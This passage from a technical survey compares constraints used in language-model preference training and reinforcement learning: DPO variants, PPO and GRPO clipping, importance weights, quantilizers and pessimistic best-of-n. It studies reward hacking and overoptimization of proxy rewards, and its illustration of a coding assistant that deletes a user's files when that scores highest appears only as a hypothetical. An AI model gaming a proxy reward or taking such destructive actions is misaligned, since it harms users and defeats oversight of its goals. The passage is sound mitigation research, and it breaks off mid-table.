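*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO to data that include ratings of how much better one response is than the other. Adding a chi-squared penalty improved the method's theoretical guarantee but could make training numerically unstable, a problem also seen in χPO. A simpler penalty, applied whenever the implicit reward difference left a fixed range, worked better in practice and improved results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It is easier to implement than a chi-squared penalty but restrains only the responses in the data.

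χPO can also be sensitive to wrong labels, because its logarithmic loss has no upper limit. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, keep its link function but replace the logarithmic loss with the squared error of the predicted preference probability. If the model is 99.9 percent sure of a preference and the label is wrong, the logarithmic loss is 6.9, while the squared error is just under 1. This change provides guarantees for data with corrupted labels or with noise added to protect privacy.

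*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, for training with a separate reward model, a gradient penalty worked better than a KL penalty, especially when the reward model was weaker. The best penalty may therefore not be a divergence.

### Choosing a penalty and β

Plain DPO is a reasonable starting point, with β between 0.05 and 0.1, one epoch and several early checkpoints. In the test on summaries, χPO showed no clear benefit at such settings. Much of the protection at these settings comes from stopping early. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty would allow ratios up to 22,000 if training reached the optimum.

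χPO is more attractive when training needs a weak penalty or many epochs, or when evaluations are too expensive to find the peak reliably. It is best to clip the log ratio before taking its exponential, and to try the fourth root if training is unstable. The clip should not be so tight that it removes the penalty on large ratios. Diversity needs checking too, because a higher win rate can come with more uniform outputs.

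A supervised term is easier to add and makes sense when preferred responses lose probability while sampled outputs get worse. Starting with its weight λ near β/2 gives the supervised term and the preference loss similar strength at first. A falling likelihood alone is a weak reason to add the term if output quality is still good.

The choice also depends on where the training responses came from. If their average log probability per token under the reference is much lower than that of the reference's own samples, the guarantees for χPO probably do not apply. Collecting new preferences on the reference's own outputs addresses this directly. PEPO is an alternative if there is enough compute to run several models.

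Each penalty needs its own search for β. The formulas for the ratio cap roughly convert one penalty's β to another's. The values below are for R = 1 and grow in proportion to R.

| Largest ratio at the optimum | β for χPO | β for the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

These limits apply to whole responses and the plain link function, so for long outputs they are more useful for comparing penalties than for setting β directly. A practical search tries values of β a factor of two or three apart and judges samples from several checkpoints of each run. The prompts for these samples should not appear in the training data, and the judge should not be the model that labeled the preferences. When two values give similar quality, the larger β is safer. If the dataset later grows fourfold, the theory for χPO suggests trying about half the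 old value.

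## Limiting importance weights in reinforcement learning

Preference training compares the policy with a fixed reference. Reinforcement learning also compares it with the older policy that produced the samples. The importance weight is the ratio of the probabilities that the current and older policies assign to an output, and it can favor outputs that hardly appear in the data. PPO and similar methods limit the effect of this ratio by clipping the update. Recent experiments suggest that a language model can be trained on fairly fresh samples without the weights, but usually not without some limit on the updates.

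### A rare action with a perfect score

Suppose a website logs 1,000 visits. On each visit, it picks an article at random and records the article, the probability of picking it, and the reward, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. One unusual article has a 0.001 probability of being picked. It appears once, and the visitor clicks on it.

To estimate how well a policy would do if it always showed this article, importance weighting multiplies each reward by the article's new probability divided by its logged probability. The weight is 1/0.001 = 1,000 for the visit with the unusual article and 0 for the other 999. The estimated value is

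(1,000 × 1 + 999 × 0)/1,000 = 1.0

This perfect score comes from a single click. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) calls the method inverse propensity scoring. It is unbiased, so its estimates average to the true value over many repeated logs. If the article's true click rate is 10 percent, the estimates average 0.1, but about nine logs in ten give an estimate of 0 and the rest give at least 1. Two clicks would give 2.0, which is impossible for a click rate.

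An optimizer turns this noise into a systematic error. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the largest errors on the rarest options. Suppose there are 100 such rare articles, each with a true click rate of 10 percent, and one common article with a click rate of 50 percent. In a typical log, nine or ten of the rare articles get an estimate of 1 or more. The chance that none does is less than one in 20,000, so a learner that picks the highest estimate almost always picks a rare article and gets a fifth of the clicks it would have got from the common one.

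### Normalizing and truncating the weights

The weights can also mislead a learner when every action has a similar reward. Swaminathan and Joachims called this problem "propensity overfitting" in 2015. As *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) explains, a learner whose rewards are all positive can maximize the sum of the weights instead of the value. If the website counted 2 points for a click and 1 for no click, a learner with a flexible policy could raise its estimate by memorizing which article each visitor saw and making that article more likely, whether or not the visitor clicked.

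Swaminathan and Joachims's self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits:

Σ w·r / Σ w

The result is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Adding a point to every reward adds a point to every policy's estimate, so it no longer changes which policy looks best.

In the website example, however, the self-normalized estimate is 1,000/1,000, still 1.0. Normalization removes the advantage of inflated weights but cannot make up for missing data. In the experiments of *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), normalization reduced the error in some settings with very large ratios, changed little in others and sometimes increased the error slightly. A learner can also exploit normalization. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*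 (2024) points out that when actions are continuous, moving the policy to or beyond the edge of the logged range shrinks the sum of the weights, which raises the estimate even though no action has improved.

Truncation replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. With a limit of 10, the rare article's estimated value falls from 1.0 to 0.01. This stops the learner from favoring it but also undervalues rare articles that are good, because even one that everyone clicks would average only 0.01. Truncation is cautious only when rewards are positive. If the single visitor had complained, and a complaint counted as −1, truncation would raise the estimate from −1.0 to −0.01 and so understate the harm.

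The effective sample size shows how little data supports an estimate. For n samples it is approximately

n/(1 + variance of the weights)

For the policy that always shows the rare article, the variance is 999, so 1,000 visits have an effective sample size of 1. This formula requires the true variance, and the sample variance can be far too low. Take a policy that shows the rare article half the time and otherwise copies the website. Its true effective sample size is about 4. But there is a 37 percent chance that the rare article never appears in the log, and then all the weights are equal and the formula gives 1,000. Checking the average weight is useful here because it should be close to 1 but would be about 0.5.

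### The clip, case by case

PPO applies importance weights to single tokens. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that is popular for training models to reason, generates several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses solve a math problem, each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.

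For each token, both methods maximize

min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where A is the advantage and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. The clip function replaces r with the nearest value between 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows what the token's own gradient does in each case.

| Advantage | r below 0.8 | r from 0.8 to 1.2 | r above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
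| Positive | raises the token | raises the token | nothing |
| Negative | nothing | lowers the token | lowers the token |

With a positive advantage and r = 1.5, the objective is clipped to 1.2·A, so making the token more likely does not increase it. With r = 0.5, the objective is 0.5·A, and the gradient still raises the token's probability. With a negative advantage, the clip stops the gradient once r falls below 0.8. It sets no upper limit on the gradient's weight, so if the token has become three times as likely, the objective is 3·A and the gradient lowers the token's probability with three times the usual weight.

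In the two cases with no gradient, updates from other samples can still move r further outside the clipping range, and the clipped term does not move it back. The clip also has no effect on the first update after each batch of samples, however large that update is, because every ratio is then 1.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Li, Elmahdy et al., 2026) describes a PPO run that failed despite clipping. The run trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Between steps 250 and 300, the share of valid tool calls fell sharply, the gradient exploded and the success rate collapsed. Shortly before, the importance weights on formatting tokens had begun to vary widely. The paper also attributes the failure to unreliable advantage estimates, which limiting the ratio cannot correct.

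Small changes can also add up over many batches, because r resets to 1 with each batch. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would counteract this, but many training runs for reasoning omit it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues omit it in most of their experiments because complex reasoning often requires a large departure from the starting model.

### Ratios and moved probability

The ratio is also a poor measure of how far the next-token distribution has moved. The table compares two changes against the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

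| Change in probability | Ratio | Within the limits? | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.003 | 3.0 | no | 0.002 |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.81 | yes | 0.19 |

The clip blocks further movement after the small change but not after the large one, even though the large one moves 95 times as much probability. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) argues that this makes the clip a bad fit for language models, whose vocabularies contain many rare tokens. The theory behind PPO limits the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. This distance equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy, so a single token's ratio is a noisy measure of it.

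The paper's replacement, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), blocks an update only if it would push r further from 1 and the distance between the old and new distributions already exceeds a limit. Computing the distance over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, which can underestimate the distance but never overestimates it. A version that tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about equally well. A limit of 0.15 would block further movement after the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, but the limit of 0.2 used in most of the larger experiments would not.

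The first comparison used 1,460 math problems that the starting model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100 percent accuracy. DPPO came close. Training with importance weights but no limit on the updates collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. Training also collapsed with a PPO-style clip whose ratio used probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of those recorded when the text was generated.

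The collapse came from at most 0.5 percent of updates, those that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. Blocking just these updates stabilized training, but blocking only drops of more than 0.8 did not. The researchers suggest that heavily penalizing a high-probability token damages what the model has already learned.

The clip also slowed learning. It mostly affected tokens with a probability below 0.15, many of them numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since" that structure an argument. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned faster when the researchers removed the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower limits for these tokens worked best. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but the model's outputs then became less varied and its rewards fell.

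In five larger experiments on math, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores. It also raised a 4-billion-parameter chat model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 59.4 to 80.9 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for GRPO. These scores come from step 150 because later versions did worse on AlpacaEval. Those later versions earned more reward, so limiting each update evidently does not prevent overoptimization of the reward model.

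DPPO is a weaker plausibility constraint than the clip for rare tokens. With a limit of 0.2, a single batch could raise a token's probability from one in a million to almost 0.2, a ratio of nearly 200,000. This is less dangerous than choosing "Net-Message" in contrastive decoding, because the next batch is sampled from the updated policy and shows whether the token earns a reward. However, this check is unreliable if the reward is flawed.

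### Rare tokens where the model is confident

In *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) also reject a fixed limit on the ratio but are stricter with some rare tokens. They study asynchronous training, which generates new responses while the policy is being updated. This saves time, but the samples are older, and one long response can come from several versions of the policy.

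In their data, log ratios were generally larger where the model was less certain of the next token, so a large ratio is normal where many tokens are plausible. The exception was positions where the model was very confident. At these positions, the sampler occasionally picks a token with almost no probability. If the generating program gives such a token a probability of 0.00001 and the training program gives it 0.0001, the ratio is 10, although the two differ by only 0.00009.

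Their method drops a token from training if the absolute value of its log ratio exceeds

√(τ·(H + ε))

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, and τ and ε are constants. The limit is wide when the model is uncertain and narrow when it is confident. After "unic", where "orn" has a probability of about 0.99, it would exclude a rare alternative with a large ratio, much as the cutoff in contrastive decoding does. DPPO would keep the alternative because it moves almost no probability.

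On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for hard-to-find information, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 37.3 percent with this method and 28.9 percent with asynchronous GRPO. Ordinary GRPO, which waits for fresh samples, scored 38.6 percent but took 2.6 times as long per step. The best competing asynchronous method, which scored 34.9 percent, limits a KL divergence computed from the token's old and new probabilities, much as DPPO does. The stricter treatment of confident positions may therefore be a real improvement, but Zhao and colleagues did not test DPPO itself.

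### One token, the prefix or the whole response

GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, but this corrects only part of the mismatch. When the policy changes, so does the chance of producing the text before the token. The exact weight for token t is therefore the product of all the ratios up to that point:

r₁ × r₂ × … × r_t

Weighting token t by the ratio of the whole response is also correct on average. But *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that the factors after token t average 1 and only add noise.

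Even the product up to token t becomes noisy in long responses. If the ratios are independent and each token contributes a chi-squared divergence of 0.001, the product's variance is 1.7 after 1,000 tokens, and the effective sample size is 37 percent of the actual sample size. After 10,000 tokens, the variance is about 22,000, so about 22,000 old responses provide as much information as one fresh response.

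Using only the token's own ratio avoids this noise but can introduce a large bias. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) derives an upper limit on the resulting error in the gradient. The limit is proportional to e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute log ratios over the response. For a response of 1,000 tokens, this factor is 1.7 if the absolute log ratios average 0.001 and about 22,000 if they average 0.01. The actual error may be much smaller, but the limit quickly becomes too large to be a useful guarantee as samples get older.

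Several methods balance bias against noise. The last column of the table below gives the weight, before any clipping, on token 500 of a 1,000-token response in which every token has become 1 percent more likely.

| Method | Weight on token t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the token's own ratio | 1.01 |
| MinPRO | own ratio × smallest earlier ratio | 1.02 |
| CTPO | product of ratios up to token t | 145 |
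| Whole-response ratio | product of all ratios | 21,000 |
| GSPO | geometric mean of all ratios | 1.01 |

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) gives every token in a response the same weight, the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Taking the mean keeps the weight close to 1 but makes the correction inexact.

CTPO, the method of Zhang, Ye and colleagues, uses the exact weight and widens the clipping range in proportion to the square root of the token's position. In their settings, the upper limit is 1.05 for the first token, 1.65 for the hundredth and about 87 for the eight-thousandth. A fixed range hardly affected early tokens but removed up to 20 percent of late ones.

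On four math contests, with a Python interpreter available, CTPO raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model to 51.4 percent, compared with 47.7 for GSPO and 43.2 for GRPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58.8, 55.5 and 54.6. The benefit of the widening clip is less certain. The clip added 3.1 points to the larger model's average, but about three quarters of that gain came from AIME 2025, a contest with only 30 problems.

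### Clipping the weight but keeping the gradient

PPO's clip discards the gradient of a token whose probability has moved too far. CISPO, introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model, keeps the gradient but caps its importance weight. With a cap of 5, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 100 gets a weight of 5, and training continues to make it more likely.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) compared these approaches on samples of different ages. The paper's own method, MinPRO, multiplies the CISPO weight by the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens. This reduces the influence of everything that follows text the current policy would probably not have written. M2PO, another method in the comparison, removes the tokens with the largest squared log ratios until the average is below a limit.

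The table shows average scores in percent on seven math benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model. A delay of one step adds 16 updates between generating a response and training on it.

| Method | No delay | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

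The choice of method makes little difference with fresh samples. When the samples are delayed, GRPO and GSPO lose around 10 points, while the other three methods lose at most about 2. MinPRO still scored 57.2 percent with a delay of 16 steps, or more than 250 updates.

These numbers make CISPO look safer than it is, because each one comes from the best checkpoint of a run, chosen on the same benchmarks. Lei and colleagues report that CISPO's training collapsed with and without a delay: rewards dropped abruptly and the output became almost random. CISPO also collapsed in the small math test of *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* and in one of its runs with a 30-billion-parameter model. In the small test, training collapsed sooner with limited weights than with unlimited ones. The researchers suspect the limit mainly weakens the signal from rare tokens, which biases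 the updates.

Lei and colleagues also tried the exact product of ratios in MinPRO with a four-step delay. It scored 52.7 percent, against 58.3 percent for the smallest ratio. This may not conflict with CTPO's good results, because Lei and colleagues kept a fixed clip range, which Zhang, Ye and colleagues also found to work worse with the product.

### Removing the weight or removing the clip

The importance weight may be unnecessary when samples are fairly fresh. In *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and set every weight to 1. Its final accuracy was about the same as with the usual weights, and training was smoother, with less repetition and a slower loss of variety.

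GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the importance ratio mostly determines how much weight each token gets. In a successful response, a token that training has already made more likely gets more weight. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of only 1/9, even though its probability most needs to be raised.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues separated the effects of the importance weight and the clip. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They used each batch of samples for two updates. Removing the weight but keeping the clip had little effect over 300 steps, while removing the clip but keeping the weight made training unstable. The weight was also unnecessary in DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO, three variants of GRPO.

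The clip was not necessary for Dr. GRPO, which does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. After 300 steps, its reward was 0.74 in the standard version, 0.71 without the weight and 0.73 without the clip. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute this stability to smaller updates. If one of eight responses is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it would triple the advantages. They did not test whether Dr. GRPO stays stable without the clip over longer runs. A different method with neither weight nor clip collapsed after 120 to 180 steps unless they added a strong KL penalty.

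With only one update per batch, the samples always come from the current policy, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the clip never acts. In this setting, GRPO first improved and then collapsed within 800 steps, while the policy drifted far from the starting model. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse, though a stronger one might have. A math model with 1.5 billion parameters also got much worse late in training. By contrast, GRPO remained stable on Countdown with 8 or 16 updates per batch, where the clip could act. The number of tokens the clip affects can therefore be misleading, since zero may mean either that the policy is stable or that nothing is restraining it.

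### Gating the most likely responses

Zhang, Kim and colleagues propose a limit that does not depend on the ratio. Their method, likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), uses no importance weight or clip. It ignores a response if its average log probability per token is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. The gate therefore removes the most likely outputs, unlike a probability floor, which removes the least likely.

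The method is based on how much the whole distribution must change when one outcome's probability p changes by a small amount δ. The smallest possible KL divergence is approximately

δ²/(2p(1 − p))

For the same δ, this is about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5. Although the formula is symmetric, LGPO gates only likely responses. Responses with a very low average probability seldom appear among the policy's own samples, and gating them as well made no difference to stability. Contrastive decoding needs the opposite rule because its search finds rare tokens that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

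LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch, a setting in which GRPO had collapsed. A control experiment tested whether it matters which responses the gate removes. It discarded the same share at random, and training collapsed within 100 steps. Letting even a small fraction of very likely responses through the gate also led to collapse.

Gating only those with a positive advantage had the same result. Punishing a response that the model is confident about therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. This agrees with the DPPO experiments, where the harmful updates lowered the probability of likely tokens in unsuccessful responses. A wrong answer may contain many correct steps, and a negative advantage penalizes all of them.

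The gate removed about a quarter of the training tokens on Countdown. Nearly half of the removed tokens had zero advantage, so the model would not have learned from them, and only 6 percent came from responses with a positive advantage. On four math benchmarks, LGPO averaged 26.0 percent with the 3-billion-parameter model and 34.0 percent with the math model, compared with 25.5 and 33.0 for GRPO. It also shortened a pass through the data from 3.37 to 2.85 hours because it does not need the old probabilities. With 16 updates per batch, it reached a final reward of 0.76 on Countdown, compared with 0.66 for the clip and 0.70 for the two combined.

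A looser threshold let training collapse early, while a stricter one discarded too much, so that rewards leveled off at a lower value before training became unstable. Zhang, Kim and colleagues recommend a threshold that removes the 10 to 20 percent of responses that are most likely. They tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, and they expect the method to work less well when samples are very old. The gate can slow the loss of variety, but it does not limit how far the policy moves from the starting model, because it does not compare the policy with any reference.

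## Testing constraints under stronger optimization

A constraint that works at the usual settings can fail under stronger optimization. For example, the gap between χPO and DPO appeared only with a weaker penalty or longer training. A useful test therefore strengthens the optimization until quality falls. Theory helps predict where that will happen, because ratio caps, KL penalties and chi-squared penalties have different guarantees.

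### A test procedure

1. Choose one dial that raises the pressure, such as a larger w, a smaller β, more updates or more candidates. Keep the constraint and everything else fixed.
2. Sweep the dial in steps of about a factor of two, from no optimization to at least ten times the planned pressure.
3. At each setting, draw new outputs for prompts that played no part in training or tuning. Record the optimized score and an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings or the share of correct answers.
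4. For the same outputs, compute how many times more probable the optimized system makes each one than the trusted distribution does. Record the average log ratio, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the ratio, and its maximum.
5. Read the outputs with the largest ratios and those with the highest scores.

The upper percentiles of the log ratio reveal rare extreme outputs better than its average does, but they require a fairly large sample. If 0.1 percent of a system's outputs exploit the score, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5 percent chance.

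Step 4 needs some adapting. A decoder that searches for a single best text gives that text a probability of 1, so its ratio is enormous for any long text. For such a decoder, the lowest token probabilities under the trusted model are more informative. Diffusion models don't readily provide probabilities, so FID and recall have to serve as rough substitutes.

The sweep should include settings in which the constraint has no effect. PPO's clip, for example, has no effect when there is only one update per batch. The sweep should also vary training time, since a DPO model can reach its best quality early in the first epoch.

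When comparing constraints, it helps to report both the peak quality and the quality at the strongest optimization setting. The peak alone favors methods that need careful tuning. Methods that hardly optimize can look best at the strongest setting, because their policies stay close to the reference and so lose little quality.

It is hard to know how far to increase optimization strength in a test. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates from the reference and returns the one with the highest proxy score. According to the theorem, as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If so, once the average began to fall, it would keep falling as n increased.

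But the theorem can't hold for every true reward. Suppose responses are bad only if their proxy scores fall between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or above the 99.999th. Best-of-n then returns a good response 90 percent of the time at n = 1, 9 percent at n = 100, 90 percent at n = 10,000 and almost never at n = 10 million. The conclusion holds if true quality rises and then falls, just once, as the proxy score increases. That is plausible for many reward models, but a sweep can't confirm it beyond the last setting tested.

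Testing many values of β normally means training a policy for each. Khalaf and colleagues offer an approximation that avoids these training runs. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, is best-of-n with a random n (one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ). If the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they are after conversion to percentiles, Best-of-Poisson has at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the ideal KL-penalized policy with the same average score. Sweeping μ can therefore preview the effect of a weaker KL penalty, but it can't show problems that arise during training, such as DPO's drift to unseen responses.

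### What a ratio cap guarantees

Suppose that a policy makes no output more than 1/q times as probable as the reference does, and let h(y) be the harm from output y, which is zero or positive. The policy's expected harm is

Σ π(y)·h(y) ≤ Σ [π_ref(y)/q]·h(y) = (1/q)·Σ π_ref(y)·h(y)

This is at most 1/q times the reference's expected harm. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful, no matter how wrong the proxy score is.

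Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which is built around this cap. It ranks the reference's outputs by proxy score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their reference probabilities. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that uses the top 10 percent therefore has at most ten times the reference's expected cost. It also achieves the highest proxy score of any policy with the same cap, because it gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows.

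No weaker rule would give the same protection, because if a policy makes even one output more than 1/q times as probable, all the harm could lie in that output. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof of this.

Best-of-n also caps the ratio, but at n. It can return an output only if that output is among the n candidates, which happens with probability at most n times the output's reference probability. A rare output with the top score has a ratio close to n, so the protection weakens as n grows.

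A quantilizer avoids this by fixing q. In practice, one can draw N candidates, keep the best qN and pick one at random. An output appears N·π_ref(y) times on average, and each appearance is picked with probability at most 1/(qN). The ratio is therefore at most 1/q for any N.

Suppose a coding assistant deletes a user's files in one of every 100,000 attempts under the reference, and these attempts get the highest proxy scores.

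| Candidates | KL divergence of best-of-n | Deletion with best-of-n | Deletion with a random pick from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

From the first row to the last, the KL divergence less than quadruples, while deletion goes from rare to almost certain.

### The price of a cap

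The same cap applies to good outputs. If the reference produces a correct proof once in 100,000 attempts, the quantilizer in the table returns one at most once in 1,000, even if the proxy score perfectly separates correct proofs from incorrect ones.

Making the selection stricter also brings less and less benefit. The LessWrong forum post *when to use quantilization* treats the choice of q as a trade-off between a higher proxy score and larger possible harm. The table shows this trade-off for normally distributed proxy scores and a reference whose average hidden harm is 0.01, with both score and harm measured in standard deviations of the proxy score.

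| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Each step multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less to the score than the step before. If the proxy score hardly varies, imitating the reference is best.

The guarantee depends on the reference, since ten times the reference's expected harm may be unacceptable if that harm is already large. MIRI's summary also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, a cap of 10 on each of ten successive decisions allows a sequence to become ten billion times as probable as under the reference.

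Carey points out that the guarantee also requires that outputs may hide harm but not unlimited benefits. Suppose that 90 percent of the reference's outputs have a hidden benefit of 1, and the 10 percent with the highest proxy scores have a hidden harm of 9. These cancel out, so the reference looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples only the harmful outputs. If hidden value has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

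A penalty on low reference probabilities can't replace the cap if the optimizer picks a single best output. An output with a reference probability of one in a million may still score highest after the penalty, and always choosing it makes it a million times as probable. *when to use quantilization* raises this objection against many ways of mixing imitation with optimization.

Carey tested quantilizers in two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, with proxy rewards that an optimizer could exploit. In the pinball game, an agent could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers trained on the best human demonstrations beat the pure optimizer in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation in only one task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game, which was not the task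 where quantilizers did best. These results test the theory only weakly, because the trained networks only approximate an ideal quantilizer, but they are still a reason for caution when using it.

### Pessimistic best-of-n

The cap on best-of-n also limits how much reward errors can grow. If the average ratio is at most n, the error limit behind χPO lets the root-mean-square error on the reference's outputs grow by a factor of at most √n. An error of 0.05 can therefore grow to at most 0.2 at n = 16. At n = 400 the limit is 1, which gives no protection if rewards run from 0 to 1.

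Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, construct cases in which the loss does grow at about this rate, √n times the reward error, where n is the number of candidates. They also prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best possible method even when n is chosen ideally. A larger n makes it more likely that a good response is available but also weakens the constraint.

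Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It applies a chi-squared penalty without any training:

1. Draw N candidates and score each with the reward model, giving r̂.
2. Find the baseline λ for which max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) averages 1 over the candidates.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to that value. Return the first one accepted.

The value in step 2 is the response's density ratio. It grows linearly with the score, so it can't exceed about R/β, where R is the range of rewards. More candidates make the sampling more accurate without raising this limit. Doing the same with a KL penalty could require a number of samples that grows exponentially with R/β. Because the reward model supplies the rewards directly, this method doesn't need χPO's extra KL term.

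The next table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the reference for Phi-3-Mini with N = 8,192, using the best β for each pessimistic result. MATH problems are harder than GSM8K problems.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
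| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The uncertainty is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 points on MATH, so the only clear gain is with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. Huang, Block and colleagues expect larger gains on tasks graded more finely than right or wrong, but they leave testing this to future work.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that the chi-squared method is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses alike, including good ones. Their method, called caution, uses a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When scoring a response, they subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the reward model's score, because a large error means the response is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable.

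The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, with the small network trained only on GSM8K. Each table cell gives the accuracy in percent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

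The penalty clearly limits the damage on GSM8K and raises the peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the reward model was apparently unreliable there. The comparison omits the chi-squared method, so the criticism of that method is only partly tested.

Some of the penalty's success may also come from answer formats. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another question, the penalty moved a correct, properly formatted response from 976th place to first. The penalty would miss wrong answers that look typical and would lower the rank of correct answers written in a new style.

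A version of the small network that predicted the features more accurately was worse at selecting responses, because it also predicted them well for unusual responses. A common alternative that predicts the features of a random network reached at most 74.9 percent on GSM8K at n = 512, so unfamiliarity seems to help mainly when measured with the reward model's features.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A ratio cap limits harm regardless of how the reward errors are distributed, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty does not. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.

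The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function, as it does for financial returns. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target average proxy reward, some policy reaches it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

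One such policy produces outputs that score above a high threshold t with probability 10/t. These outputs alone add about 10 or more to the average score. The table compares the penalty when outputs from the reference score above t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and with probability e^(−t) (a light tail).

| Threshold t | Probability of scoring above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
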